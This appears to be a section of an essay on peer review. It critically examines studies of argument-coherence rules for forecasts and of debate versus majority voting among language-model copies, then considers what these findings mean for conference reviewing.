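A stricter way to use reasons is to reject any forecast that conflicts with the forecaster's own view of the arguments. Irwin, Rago and Toni designed such a system in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*. Someone proposes a probability, such as a 75% chance that the organisers would cancel or postpone the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. Others add arguments that the figure should be higher or lower, and further arguments supporting or opposing those. Each participant votes on the supporting and opposing arguments and makes a forecast.

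For each participant, the DF-QuAD formula turns the votes into a strength for every "higher" and "lower" argument. The system then subtracts the average strength of the "lower" arguments from that of the "higher" ones. If Alice's "higher" arguments average 0.3 and her "lower" ones 0.8, her result is −0.5. This means her forecast must be below 75%, but by no more than 50% in relative terms, so it must be at least 37.5%. If she enters 80% or 20%, the system blocks the forecast until she changes it, changes her votes or adds an argument.

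The second rule measures the change relative to the proposed probability, so how far participants may move depends on how the question is worded. If the proposal is a 10% chance that an event will happen, even a participant with the highest possible result of 1 can't go above 20%. If the question instead asks whether the event won't happen, the proposal becomes 90%, and the same participant may go down to 0%, which means the event is certain to happen.

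The researchers tested the system on four past debates from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, with 698 forecasts by 242 people.

| Debate | Brier score of the original group | Brier score with the blocking rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.526 |

The group's forecasts improved in three debates and got clearly worse in one. The paper reports that the average score, where lower is better, fell from 0.217 to 0.204. The four original scores do average 0.217, but the four new ones average 0.214, so the real improvement is probably about 1%.

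The people in these debates had never voted on arguments, so a program inferred votes from their comments. It entered a neutral vote where someone had not mentioned an argument, which was the most common case. Judged by these votes, 82% of the forecasts broke a rule, and the program replaced each of those forecasts with the nearest permitted number. More than half of the violations were forecasts too far from the proposed probability, which in this test was the average of the forecasts made around that time. The rules therefore mostly pulled outlying forecasts towards the group's average. The test doesn't show what would happen if people had to reconcile their forecasts with their arguments themselves.

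*Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses a simpler rule and discards forecasts that break it. A forecaster votes on the arguments, and DF-QuAD calculates how strongly the votes favour the event. The forecast must be above some expected probability if the result is above 0.5, and below it if the result is below 0.5.

They first tried this with 169 visitors to a London science festival in June 2024. The table shows the average forecasts for three questions, with the number of people in brackets. Gorur and colleagues took the expected probabilities in the last column from betting odds or Metaculus, a forecasting site.

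| Question | Odds or Metaculus | All visitors | Those who pass the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| England wins Euro 2024 | 20% | 38% (83) | 35% (27) |
| Labour wins a majority | 95% | 61% (54) | 63% (6) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 60% (38) | 77% (6) |

Gorur and colleagues count this as an improvement because each average moved closer to the outside forecast. But they had used the same forecast to decide whom to keep, so the test is partly circular. When they set the expected probability at a neutral 50%, the average for England moved slightly further from the outside forecast, to 39%. Two of the averages in the last column also come from only six people.

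Their second test used language models and 2,923 claims about real events whose outcomes were known. Each model gave a probability directly, then wrote one argument for the claim and one against it and rated their strength. Llama 3's forecasts were right 75% of the time overall and 82% of the time when they agreed with its arguments. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 69% and 80%. Mistral and Mixtral were each three percentage points more accurate when their forecasts agreed with their arguments than they were overall.

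These gains come from comparing all the claims with a selected subset, which may have been easier. The figures also imply that Llama 3's discarded forecasts were right about 69% of the time, so reversing them would have lowered accuracy. The rule can flag a doubtful forecast but doesn't supply a better one. It discarded 56% of Llama 3's forecasts, and a conference can't leave that share of its papers undecided. The rule should also be compared with calling every claim false. The claims came from the possible answers to 595 questions, so if each question had one correct answer, that approach would have been right about 80% of the time.

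In the last test, 46 people judged whether a fictional forecaster's prediction fitted his votes on the arguments. They agreed with the rule in 96 of 184 cases, or 52%. In 76 of the other 88, they accepted a prediction that the rule rejected. Gorur and colleagues conclude that people aren't naturally coherent and need a rule to enforce it. The rule might also be too crude, because the votes record only whether a person agrees with an argument, not how important they think it is. A person can agree with an argument against an event, think it unimportant, and still expect the event. Reviewers do the same when they list three small weaknesses and one decisive strength and recommend acceptance.

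### Debate and voting among language models

Researchers can use language models to compare discussion with averaging thousands of times. Typically, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the majority answer is used. Early studies reported that this raised accuracy, but they often compared it with a single model, so the gain could have come from the final vote rather than the discussion.

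In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate. Across seven sets of test questions, a majority vote among the first, independent answers accounted for most of the gain that others had credited to debate. Their proposed explanation is a mathematical model of debate in which each copy updates its belief according to the answers it sees, but its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, and these shifts cancel out on average.

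A simplified case shows why voting before the debate can be better. Suppose three of five copies have the right answer, and each of the five then adopts the answer of a randomly chosen copy. The expected number of right answers is still three, but the majority, which was right at first, is right only 68% of the time afterwards.

The model leaves out the main argument for debate, that a correct explanation should persuade more easily than a wrong one. If that happens often enough, beliefs move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues found that debate did help when they changed the procedure to make correct answers more likely to be kept. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that five debate methods often failed to beat simpler ones across nine sets of questions, but that mixing different models improved the results. Copies of one model have much the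 same knowledge and make similar mistakes, so debate between them adds little new information.

These experiments used models weaker than the newest ones, and a stronger model may be better at recognising a sound argument. They still show that discussion should be compared with a vote or an average of the same participants' first answers, because a single participant is too easy to beat.

### What carries over to peer review

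*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by researchers who helped develop the repliCATS procedure, recommends that journals organise peer review in a similar way. A conference could easily copy the order of the steps, because reviewers already write separately and give reasons. It would only need to collect the second scores privately and combine them without asking for a consensus. Reviewers could then change their scores unobserved, and would have no reason to raise them just to end an exchange with the authors.

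The time for discussion is harder to find. Fifteen minutes of live discussion among four reviewers takes one hour of their combined time per paper. For the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025, that would be about 11 working years, not counting facilitators' time or the work of scheduling the meetings. Limiting discussion to papers near the acceptance line, or to those where reviewers disagree about a fact, would take much less time.

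Unlike most reviewers, forecasters also learn how good they are. In the Good Judgment data, a person's accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, higher than for any other indicator that Karvetski and colleagues tested. A conference has no such record for its reviewers. It also can't train a model to recognise good reasons in reviews as Karvetski and colleagues did for forecasts, because they learned which features mattered from more than 55,000 forecasts on 368 questions with known outcomes. A conference could keep a record on narrow questions, such as how often a reviewer's report of a broken proof turned out to be correct, but collecting enough cases would take years for most reviewers.

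The larger difference is that a replication either finds the effect or doesn't, so when two forecasters disagree, at least one of them can learn something. By contrast, two reviewers who disagree about accepting a careful but unsurprising paper may agree about every fact and still want different things from the conference. Discussion can help them notice this. But if one of them then gives way, nobody can check against an outcome whether the new score is better than the old one, and the conference has lost a record of what that reviewer valued.
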